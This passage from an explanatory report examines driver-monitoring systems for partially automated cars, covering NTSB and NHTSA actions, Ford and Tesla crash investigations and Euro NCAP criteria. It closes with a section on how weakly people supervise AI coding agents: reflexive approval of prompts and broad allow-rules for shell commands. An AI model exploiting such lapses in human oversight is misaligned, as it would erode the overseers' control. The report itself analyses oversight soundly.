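After Williston the NTSB sent two recommendations to the six carmakers that then sold Level 2 systems in the United States. It asked them to add safeguards to stop the automation from working in conditions it was not designed for (H-17-41) and to develop a better way of sensing whether the driver was engaged (H-17-42). In October 2021 Homendy wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the other five companies had replied and Tesla had not. In its 2026 report the NTSB still grades one of the six responses to H-17-42 as unacceptable. Ford was not among the six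 because it did not yet sell such a system, but the gaze camera and mapped highways of its later system partly addressed both recommendations.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked the regulator, NHTSA, in 2020 to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that would "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation" (recommendation H-20-3). In two companion recommendations, it asked SAE to cooperate and NHTSA to make the resulting standard compulsory. SAE never replied. NHTSA carried out research and told the NTSB in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write a standard alone. It had not done so by March 2026. The NTSB still closed H-20-3 as "Acceptable Action/Superseded" because of the research, and replaced it with a more specific recommendation.

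The 2026 investigation produced six new recommendations, which the NTSB set out in letters on 14 April.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems on keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, setting top speeds, and having other safety systems on at the same time |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes |
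| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record how the automation was working |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that catches repeated short glances away and phones held in the line of sight, and that alerts drivers promptly |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit speeding more tightly |

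Both requests to Ford concern new vehicles, so full compliance would not change the cars already on the road. H-26-1 is a request only for guidelines. The department has published four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but they cover Levels 3 to 5 and leave out the systems sold in large numbers.

The NTSB also repeated an older request, H-22-22, for technology in all new cars that stops or limits a drunk driver. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024. A statute carries more force than a recommendation, but as of March 2026 NHTSA had not issued the rule. It had asked for public comments, received more than 18,000, and given no date for a rule.

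### What crash files cannot show

Investigators select serious crashes, so their files don't include trips on which the driver looked away and nothing happened, or on which the automation prevented a collision. Investigations can show how a lapse in attention leads to a death, but not how often that happens or whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall.

*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes thought to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths. Comparing that toll with the average for all US roads, about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, requires knowing how far Teslas have been driven with these systems on. Two dozen deaths would match the average if the distance were 2 billion miles, and would be a tenth of the average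 if it were 20 billion. Even with the right mileage, the comparison would be poor, because special investigations do not cover every crash and the national figure includes old cars and dangerous rural roads.

Official crash counts are also not comparable between carmakers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford had filed 35. The NTSB doubts that the difference reflects safety alone, because Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes, while Ford's data programmes were not designed to do so. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

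We also cannot tell from a single case what would have happened without the automation. In 2023 more than 12,000 people died in US crashes involving a drunk driver, and presumably most of those crashes involved ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed that night even with BlueCruise switched off, or she might have been less likely to hold the phone if she had been steering. The NTSB's finding of overreliance is a judgement about her state of mind, based on an earlier alert and the position of her hands.

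### Evidence on crash rates

The NTSB describes a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that compared the crash rates of cars with Level 2 systems and the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the IIHS found that the cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less. It concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

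Simpler technology did much better. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together halved rear-end crashes. One likely reason is that emergency braking backs up a person who is still driving, while partial automation does much of the driving and relies on the person as the backup.

In the 2024 study, cars equipped with Level 2 systems did not do measurably better or worse than cars without them, so the result does not show that the systems cause crashes. The study compared cars by whether they had the feature, and owners may have used it for only a small part of their driving, which would hide a modest effect in either direction. The systems studied were also older than BlueCruise and far less capable than Tesla's current one.

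Tesla makes a much larger claim for that system, which it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, though it is still a Level 2 system. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* summarises a Reuters investigation of the figure. Reuters found that, for cars with FSD, Tesla had counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but had compared them with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones. If one crash in five set off an airbag, this method would make two equally safe groups of cars appear to differ fivefold. Tesla had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

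In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claim or requested the underlying crash data. Tesla had told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumed a Tesla running FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States. Sweden's transport agency said it would "look behind headline figures". None of this proves FSD is unsafe. A fair test would compare crashes of equal severity, in cars of similar age, on similar roads. Even that test would measure the software and the driver together, so a good result could come partly from drivers who took over in time.

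### The Katy crash

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself, but according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged FSD and then overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

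The Associated Press (2026) noted that this suggests the software was not to blame. This also supported the account Tesla gave in June. The local news site Covering Katy reports that prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

The case is a reason not to rely on a driver's account of what the automation was doing. The same caution applies to the 2024 crashes, in which the San Antonio driver said he had been paying attention and the Philadelphia driver said she was going no faster than 64 mph. Crash counts also need care, because under NHTSA's reporting rule a fatal crash can be counted as a Level 2 crash if it happens within 30 seconds after the driver takes over from the automation.

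The driver in the Katy crash did act, and his action made the car more dangerous, so this was not a case of a supervisor failing to step in. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal.

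## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

Both Fords in the 2024 crashes had a camera facing the driver, and both cars classed the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before impact. A driver monitoring system takes sensor readings and applies a rule to them to class the driver as attentive or inattentive. If the driver is classed as inattentive, the system gives a sequence of alerts to regain the driver's attention. If the alerts fail, it makes a final response, such as slowing the car.

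### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel, so it misses a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it and responds to a knee that nudges it. It cannot detect where the driver is looking. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, analysed video of 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied on torque to monitor drivers and did not use the cabin camera. In 52% of the alerts that went no further than the first stage, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers also cleared 126 of the 3,858 alerts with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 by turning a small scroll wheel that the car accepted as a sign of engagement.

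Some cars instead use touch sensors in the wheel, which should detect a resting hand but also don't track where the driver is looking.

A gaze camera measures attention more directly. Ford's sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's head position and gaze direction. Software assigns each reading to a zone, such as the windscreen, instrument cluster, central screen or footwells, and treats only gaze at the windscreen as attentive. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car checks both gaze and torque. In hands-free mode, it needs torque only to switch the system on, then checks only gaze.

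Cameras need a clear view of the driver's face. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European New Car Assessment Programme's safety rating, calls for cameras that work in darkness and on drivers wearing face masks or clear glasses. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel may stop them from working, but the car must tell the driver within ten seconds when this happens. The protocol also tests "owl" movements, in which the driver looks away by turning the whole head, and "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracked only the head would miss lizard movements.

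Even accurate gaze tracking measures only where a driver is looking. In Victor's test-track experiments, drivers crashed into objects they were looking at, and a driver's mind can wander without their eyes moving. Ford did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only while the driver is steering.

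### How the alerts escalate

The Ford cars in the two crashes gave a first alert after the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A driver looking at the instrument cluster saw a message there, and a driver looking anywhere else also heard a chime. If the driver didn't respond to the message alone, the chime followed three seconds later. The car then added a continuous sound and an alert the driver could feel, and finally braked to 10 km/h (about 6 mph) or to a complete stop.

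The Tesla in Mueller's study began its warnings with a silent message on its central screen, which could last about 15 seconds. It then beeped once, then twice, and finally sounded a continuous tone while slowing down and locking the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. Carmakers often start with gentle warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking hard. But this may leave an inattentive driver inattentive for longer.

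### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The NTSB recovered a record of the San Antonio driver's glances from the camera's memory, which kept only the last five seconds. The table shows these glances and adds two running counts, both starting from zero when the recording begins.

| Where the driver looked | Duration (seconds) | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
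| Central screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Central screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The driver looked away for four seconds out of five, but Ford's timer for looking away never passed 1.6 seconds. It restarted whenever the camera detected a look ahead of at least 0.2 seconds, which is too short to recognise a stationary car and start to react. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance ahead for 0.2 seconds for a whole trip without an alert, while watching the road about 4% of the time.

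A stricter limit on single glances would not have caught this pattern. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no glance away from the road last more than two seconds, and all three of these were shorter.

### Counting repeated glances

Euro NCAP also gives points to cars that add up the time a driver spends glancing away from the road. It counts a driver as distracted after a total of 10 seconds looking away within a 30-second period. In a conference paper on the programme's approach, Palao explains that the link with crash risk is best understood for a single long glance, and that switching attention back and forth also raises the risk "at some point". The threshold for repeated glances is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

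According to the NTSB, only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under Euro NCAP's own protocol, which gives no such figure, the episode ends when the driver has looked ahead for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers are to follow the reset time the carmaker has declared.

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, well over the limit of 10. It added the four seconds in the table to two longer looks away, which had set off alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The estimate is a range because the records do not show whether each longer look had lasted five or eight seconds when the chime sounded.

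This estimate is somewhat too high, because most of the look that set off the alert at 29 seconds happened before the 30-second period began. Only the last second of that look counts, which reduces the recorded minimum to about 10 seconds, right at the threshold. The true figure was probably higher than that, because the driver must have taken some time to respond to each alert and there are no detailed gaze records for most of the period.

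The rule also applies to earlier periods, such as the 30 seconds that ended with the second alert. Both of the longer looks fall within that period and together lasted at least 10 seconds, so a car that added them up could have identified a pattern of distraction eight seconds before impact. But if the driver looked at the road for two seconds at any time between the alerts, the count would have restarted and might have reached 10 seconds only in the last few seconds before impact, or not at all.

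Another alert might not have prevented the crash, since two had already sounded in that half minute. The second came when the Honda was in plain view, and three seconds later the driver was looking at the central screen again. Each time, a brief look up was enough to keep the alert from escalating. Requiring a longer look might have helped more than an extra chime, because two uninterrupted seconds watching the road would have given him a better chance of recognising the stopped car.

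### Looking at the road, or at something in front of it

In Philadelphia, the driver received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, but for the last five seconds the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. NTSB investigators later recreated her position in a parked car of the same model. They found that the system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and a driver looking at an object in the same line of sight. The camera faces the driver, so it can measure the direction of her eyes but not what they are focused on.

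A rule that adds up glances would not solve this problem, because it would count time spent looking at such an object as time spent watching the road. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting phones in several positions, but even its harder tests leave out part of the view through the windscreen. A car could therefore earn full marks for phone detection and still miss some phone use.

### How drivers adapt to alerts

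The drivers in Mueller's study received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or one every 3.2 miles. This rate is partly evidence of how far drivers depart from what carmakers expect of them, which is how the NTSB cites it. It also reflects the weakness of the torque sensor, because many of the alerts went to people who had a hand on the wheel. The number of alerts varied widely between drivers, with an average of 276 each and a standard deviation of 381.

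The table shows how the alerts changed over the month. The first two columns of figures are estimated rates per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, and the last is a count.

| Week | Alerts that stopped at the first stage | Alerts that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to stop the alerts before they escalated, but they also set off more of them. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned the timing of the alert sequence and used the gaps in it, disengaging more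 often but for shorter periods.

The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because Tesla showed its messages on the central screen, the car's only display. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

Lockouts became rarer, and Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that lockouts deter serious misuse, even among people inclined to it. The evidence is thin, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch the system back on during the same trip, sometimes within seconds, so they may not have noticed or understood the message.

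The study also had no comparison group driving without alerts, and its analysis of behaviour covered only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it cannot show whether the alerts made people more attentive over a whole trip. A fall in escalated alerts could mean that drivers were watching the road more, or only that they were nudging the wheel sooner.

Some evidence supports more forceful alerts. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to respond when an alert combined sight, sound and touch, although some drivers on test tracks still ignored alerts long enough to reach the emergency stage. They suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how many the driver has already had on that trip. The last suggestion is especially relevant to San Antonio, where Ford's system treated the second alert in 21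 seconds just like the first. The researchers say these changes still need testing.

### Requirements in Europe and the United States

Since 2024 the European Union has required new car models to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. In July 2026 the requirement was extended to all new cars. It applies whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States has no equivalent standard, so carmakers there can decide how long a driver may look away.

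Euro NCAP's rating goes further than a basic warning, but it is voluntary, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The table compares the rating with the system in the two 2022-model Fords.

| | Ford's system | Euro NCAP criteria, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted together | 10 seconds within 30, or another method the carmaker can justify |
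| Phone use | No specific detection | Points for detecting it in several positions |
| Drowsiness, alcohol or drugs | Not detected by the camera system | Points for detecting them |
| Driver who does not respond | Car slows to 10 km/h or stops | Points for slowing below 10 km/h or stopping safely |

To earn any points for monitoring, a car must have the system on at the start of every journey. The driver must not be able to turn it off with a single push of a button or make it less sensitive.

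Nearly two-thirds of the points for distraction, including phone use, depend on what the car does besides warning the driver. Within one second of the driver looking away, the car should prepare to give collision warnings or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 75 mph, a car travels about seven metres in that time. Reacting earlier in this way would not have helped in San Antonio, where the braking system never recognised the Honda as a hazard.

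The rating also allows carmakers that offer this earlier response to stop distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This could weaken the rating, because a driver like the one in San Antonio might then receive fewer alerts than Ford's system gave.

The concession is presumably there because drivers annoyed by frequent alerts may switch the system off. Some evidence suggests that Euro NCAP's thresholds are not excessive. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) found that drivers in ordinary traffic met the definition of a long distraction once every 1.1 hours and of repeated short glances once every 4.8 hours. The company sells driver monitoring technology, so it has an interest in the result. Euro NCAP's testers also drive each car on public roads and note any irrelevant alerts, and the programme can withhold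 points if drivers are likely to find a feature unacceptable.

In the United States, ratings are the main outside check on these systems. The IIHS began rating partial automation safeguards in 2024. It tests how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it notices the driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a simple trick, such as attaching a weight to the wheel, defeats the hands-on requirement. Consumer Reports had begun its own ratings a year earlier. The NTSB notes that the two organisations disagreed about some vehicles, and argues that the industry needs authoritative guidance on what makes a system safe.

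### Keeping drivers engaged by design

Alerts come only after a driver has stopped watching, and the Tesla drivers learned to work around them. The San Antonio driver also stayed within what Ford's system allowed for most of the last half minute before the crash. These weaknesses help explain why the NTSB prefers automation designed to keep drivers engaged.

The best-studied example is shared steering, in which the automation stays on when the driver steers within the lane. The IIHS surveyed 1,260 regular users of systems from Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in a situation most people would find unnerving. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that people hesitate to steer if they then have to switch the system back on. But the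 survey recorded only what people said they would do, and the brands may attract different kinds of driver.

Research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, which the NTSB cites, suggests another reason shared steering may help. If the driver can overrule the automation with little effort, the car holds its lane less precisely. The driver can feel these small imperfections, which discourages overreliance.

Smoother automation may make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites the Volvo trials as evidence that later systems, which steer for longer without interruption, make drivers considerably more distracted. But Ian Reagan, who led the trials, told the IIHS that "we couldn't say for sure" that the software was responsible.

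Shared steering cannot replace monitoring, because it would do little about a drunk driver or someone determined to use a phone. It also helps only when the driver is holding the wheel. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. Ford sells the hands-free mode by subscription, and owners who don't subscribe get the hands-required version, in which shared steering has a better chance of keeping them engaged.

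## The recall that treated driver misuse as a product defect

The NTSB could only ask Tesla to monitor its drivers better, but NHTSA can order recalls. An investigation NHTSA opened in 2021 ended with a recall of two million Teslas because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing Autopilot.

### From eleven incidents to 956 crashes

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of eleven incidents on 13 August 2021. Each involved a stationary emergency vehicle and a Tesla using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. On 8 June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). Fortune (2022) reported that in most of the 16 crashes then under review, the Tesla had given a collision alert just before impact. NHTSA also found that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing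 to avoid the crash.

Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They studied video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for 446 of them and relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts for the other 510, with video and logs for some. The table shows how NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes.

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
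|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the top three rows and set the rest aside.

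For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and less than two seconds in eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with records of the driver's reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a truck that was turning across a rural highway, much as in Williston seven years earlier.

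The accidental switch-offs had a different cause. Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied in depth, the crash came within five seconds.

NHTSA relied on the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible. It did not claim that Autopilot crashed more often than other systems. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to police set off an airbag.

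### Why a driver's lapse became a defect in the car

In its *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the case on 25 April 2024, NHTSA attributed the problem to a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities", though nothing in the cars had broken. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the control, so drivers trusted it more than they should have, and its checks failed to ensure that they kept watching. NHTSA concluded that this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", including at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a part.

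The drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks and still crashed, so it is hard to blame the crashes on a few people who defied the system. If ordinary drivers can pass every check without supervising the car, their inattention is a predictable result of the design.

The agency also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. In the other cars it tested, lane-centring paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency criticised the name Autopilot, since competitors generally used more modest words such as "assist" or "team".

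On this reasoning, the same attention check could be adequate in one car and defective in another that does more of the driving. A carmaker could correct the mismatch either by checking drivers more strictly or by restricting what the automation does.

After seven weeks of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided on 5 December 2023 to recall the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". In its recall report, Tesla called the driver "the operator of the vehicle", responsible for keeping both hands and attention on the task at all times. Yet Tesla also described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and estimated that all 2,031,220 cars had it. NHTSA later wrote that its findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion, which is true of the wording but omits the disagreement. Because Tesla agreed to the recall,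 NHTSA never had to defend its reasoning in court.

### What the recall changed

The remedy for Recall 23V-838 was a free software update, which Tesla began sending to cars over the air in December 2023. In a letter to Tesla the following May, NHTSA (2024) divided the remedy into five parts.

| Problem | Change | Limits of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has gone off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk. Overriding the steering then cancels cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can turn it on or off, even while driving |
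| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop watching during a trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Depends on the car detecting the lapses |
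| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The week-long suspension is the strongest of these measures. It gives drivers a reason to avoid repeated lapses, and it lasts much longer than the single-trip lockout that Mueller and colleagues studied. But it affects only drivers who fail the checks, and the drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes had passed them. Its value therefore depends on how much stricter the checks became.

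The one-pull option has mixed effects. A small steering correction can switch off the whole system, so the car slows down, and a driver is more likely to notice that than a car that silently stops steering. But this may also discourage drivers from steering, although a single pull turns the system back on. The option also makes Autopilot easier to activate, and NHTSA had named ease of activation as one reason drivers trusted Autopilot too much.

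Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but the recall did not restrict it to them. The NTSB had asked for such limits after the Williston crash. The recall only required more of the driver near traffic controls on other roads.

### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened a new inquiry, recall query RQ24-009, on the day it closed the old one. The query's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three patterns had continued.

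Twenty crashes in about four and a half months may still be an improvement. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. But the later count was preliminary, and many cars did not yet have the software remedy at the start of that period. A fair comparison requires the distance driven with and without the remedy, and the agency asked Tesla for weekly figures.

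The agency also tested updated cars at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Michigan Public (2024) reported that investigators found no difference in the warnings, but the letter to Tesla supports only the narrower finding. The update may have made more difference when the camera had a clear view. However, covering the camera is an obvious way for a driver to avoid being watched.

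Tesla had meanwhile released separate updates to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left these out of the recall, since both concerned problems the agency had already raised.

Many of the agency's other questions concerned human factors, the study of how people use machines. It asked Tesla to list every human-factors job connected with Autopilot since the system began, along with how many people held each job and what experience they had. Tesla, which was laying off staff at the time, also had to explain why any of those jobs no longer existed. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had tested each part of the remedy on people and whether the company had predicted how many crashes each part would prevent. An engineer can confirm that an alert appears in larger type by looking at the screen, but has to study drivers to find out whether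 they respond to it.

The answers were due on 1 July 2024. That August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla more time for some of them. The query still appears to be open in December 2026, with no published finding on whether the remedy works.

### The probes of Full Self-Driving

The recall query does not cover FSD, which NHTSA has investigated separately, and mostly for the car's own mistakes.

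In October 2025, NHTSA opened a probe of 2,882,566 vehicles, which PBS described as essentially every Tesla with FSD. More than 50 reported traffic violations and a series of crashes prompted the probe, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over the video and data logs for the incidents.

That same month the agency upgraded another probe, of about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis (EA26-002). The probe concerns poor visibility and covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*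 reports that, by Tesla's account, its software fix would have prevented only three of the nine incidents. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

A late alert matters even to a conscientious driver, who may rely on the car to report that its cameras are failing. But EA22-002 examined whether the car does enough to keep its driver watching, which is not the main focus of either probe.

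Reported crashes have continued. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further filings in November. These counts are weak evidence about safety without figures for the distance driven.

### Videos of sleeping drivers

On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about an NBC News investigation. NBC had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. Some drivers told NBC they had evaded the cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view, and Electrek mentions owners who drape a folded banknote over it.

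Forty-three videos cannot show how common sleeping is among millions of drivers, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring did not stop those cars from driving on while the driver slept. ISO's standard gives a nearly identical case as an example of misuse, so Tesla could hardly have failed to foresee it.

The letter also addressed a change in Tesla's messages to drivers. Raja Krishnamoorthi's office (2026), in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, cited a WIRED report that software update 2025.32.3 had introduced the prompt "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". FSD needs an alert supervisor, but this prompt encourages drivers to use it when they may not be alert. Hold-the-lane steering may make a drowsy driver safer for the next minute, but advice to stop and rest would avoid the supervision problem.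 Tesla's requirement that drivers using FSD keep their hands on the wheel also seems looser in practice. Many drivers described long periods with their hands off, according to Claims Journal.

Krishnamoorthi asked five questions and requested answers by 30 September. One was what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the driver monitoring in these cars as a safety defect. European regulators had by then approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

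### What a software recall can repair

An over-the-air recall reaches cars quickly and cheaply. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90% of the recalled Teslas had the remedy by the first report in May 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Software can also correct much of what a car does by itself. In April 2026, after software updates, NHTSA closed a probe of a Tesla feature for moving a parked car by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes but no injuries, so the stakes were also much lower than in the recall.

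Hardware limits what a software update can fix, because the recalled cars go back to 2012 and an update cannot add a camera to a car built without one. A manufacturer can also easily change the software again, as Tesla did with the checks after activation, so a regulator has to keep testing a remedy after approving it.

Missy Cummings, a professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that no monitoring technology can force a driver to concentrate. That is a reason to restrict the automation as well as monitor the driver, and software could also have imposed some restrictions. Tesla could have used map data to limit Autosteer to the highways it was designed for, as Ford did with hands-free BlueCruise. It could probably also have let drivers steer without switching Autosteer off. The recall made neither change and kept the name Autopilot. According to a CNBC report cited by Senator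 Markey's office, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive.

The 98.8% completion rate counts cars with the new software, even if their owners never turned on the one-pull option. It does not measure whether drivers watch the road more. NHTSA asked Tesla for data that would help show whether they do, including weekly counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions.

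## How closely people supervise AI agents

The maker of a coding agent mostly sees clicks and settings. It can tell how often users approve or refuse an action, interrupt the agent or switch off approval prompts, but not whether anyone read the request. A carmaker can check a driver's attention more directly with a camera.

### What approval rates can show

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

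Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough evidence. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests and someone who never looked would approve 100%. The real rate is lower than both, presumably because users also refuse harmless actions that seem unnecessary or misguided. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from less careful users, better agents or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

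The rejected plans show that users do object when they have something they can judge. But a plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and asking for a different one takes little effort. Users would not necessarily refuse 39% of commands, even if they read them as carefully as they read plans.

### Switching the prompts off

Many Claude Code users avoid permission prompts by writing allow-rules, which give standing permission for a type of command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as broad because a Python script can also delete files. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very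 broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

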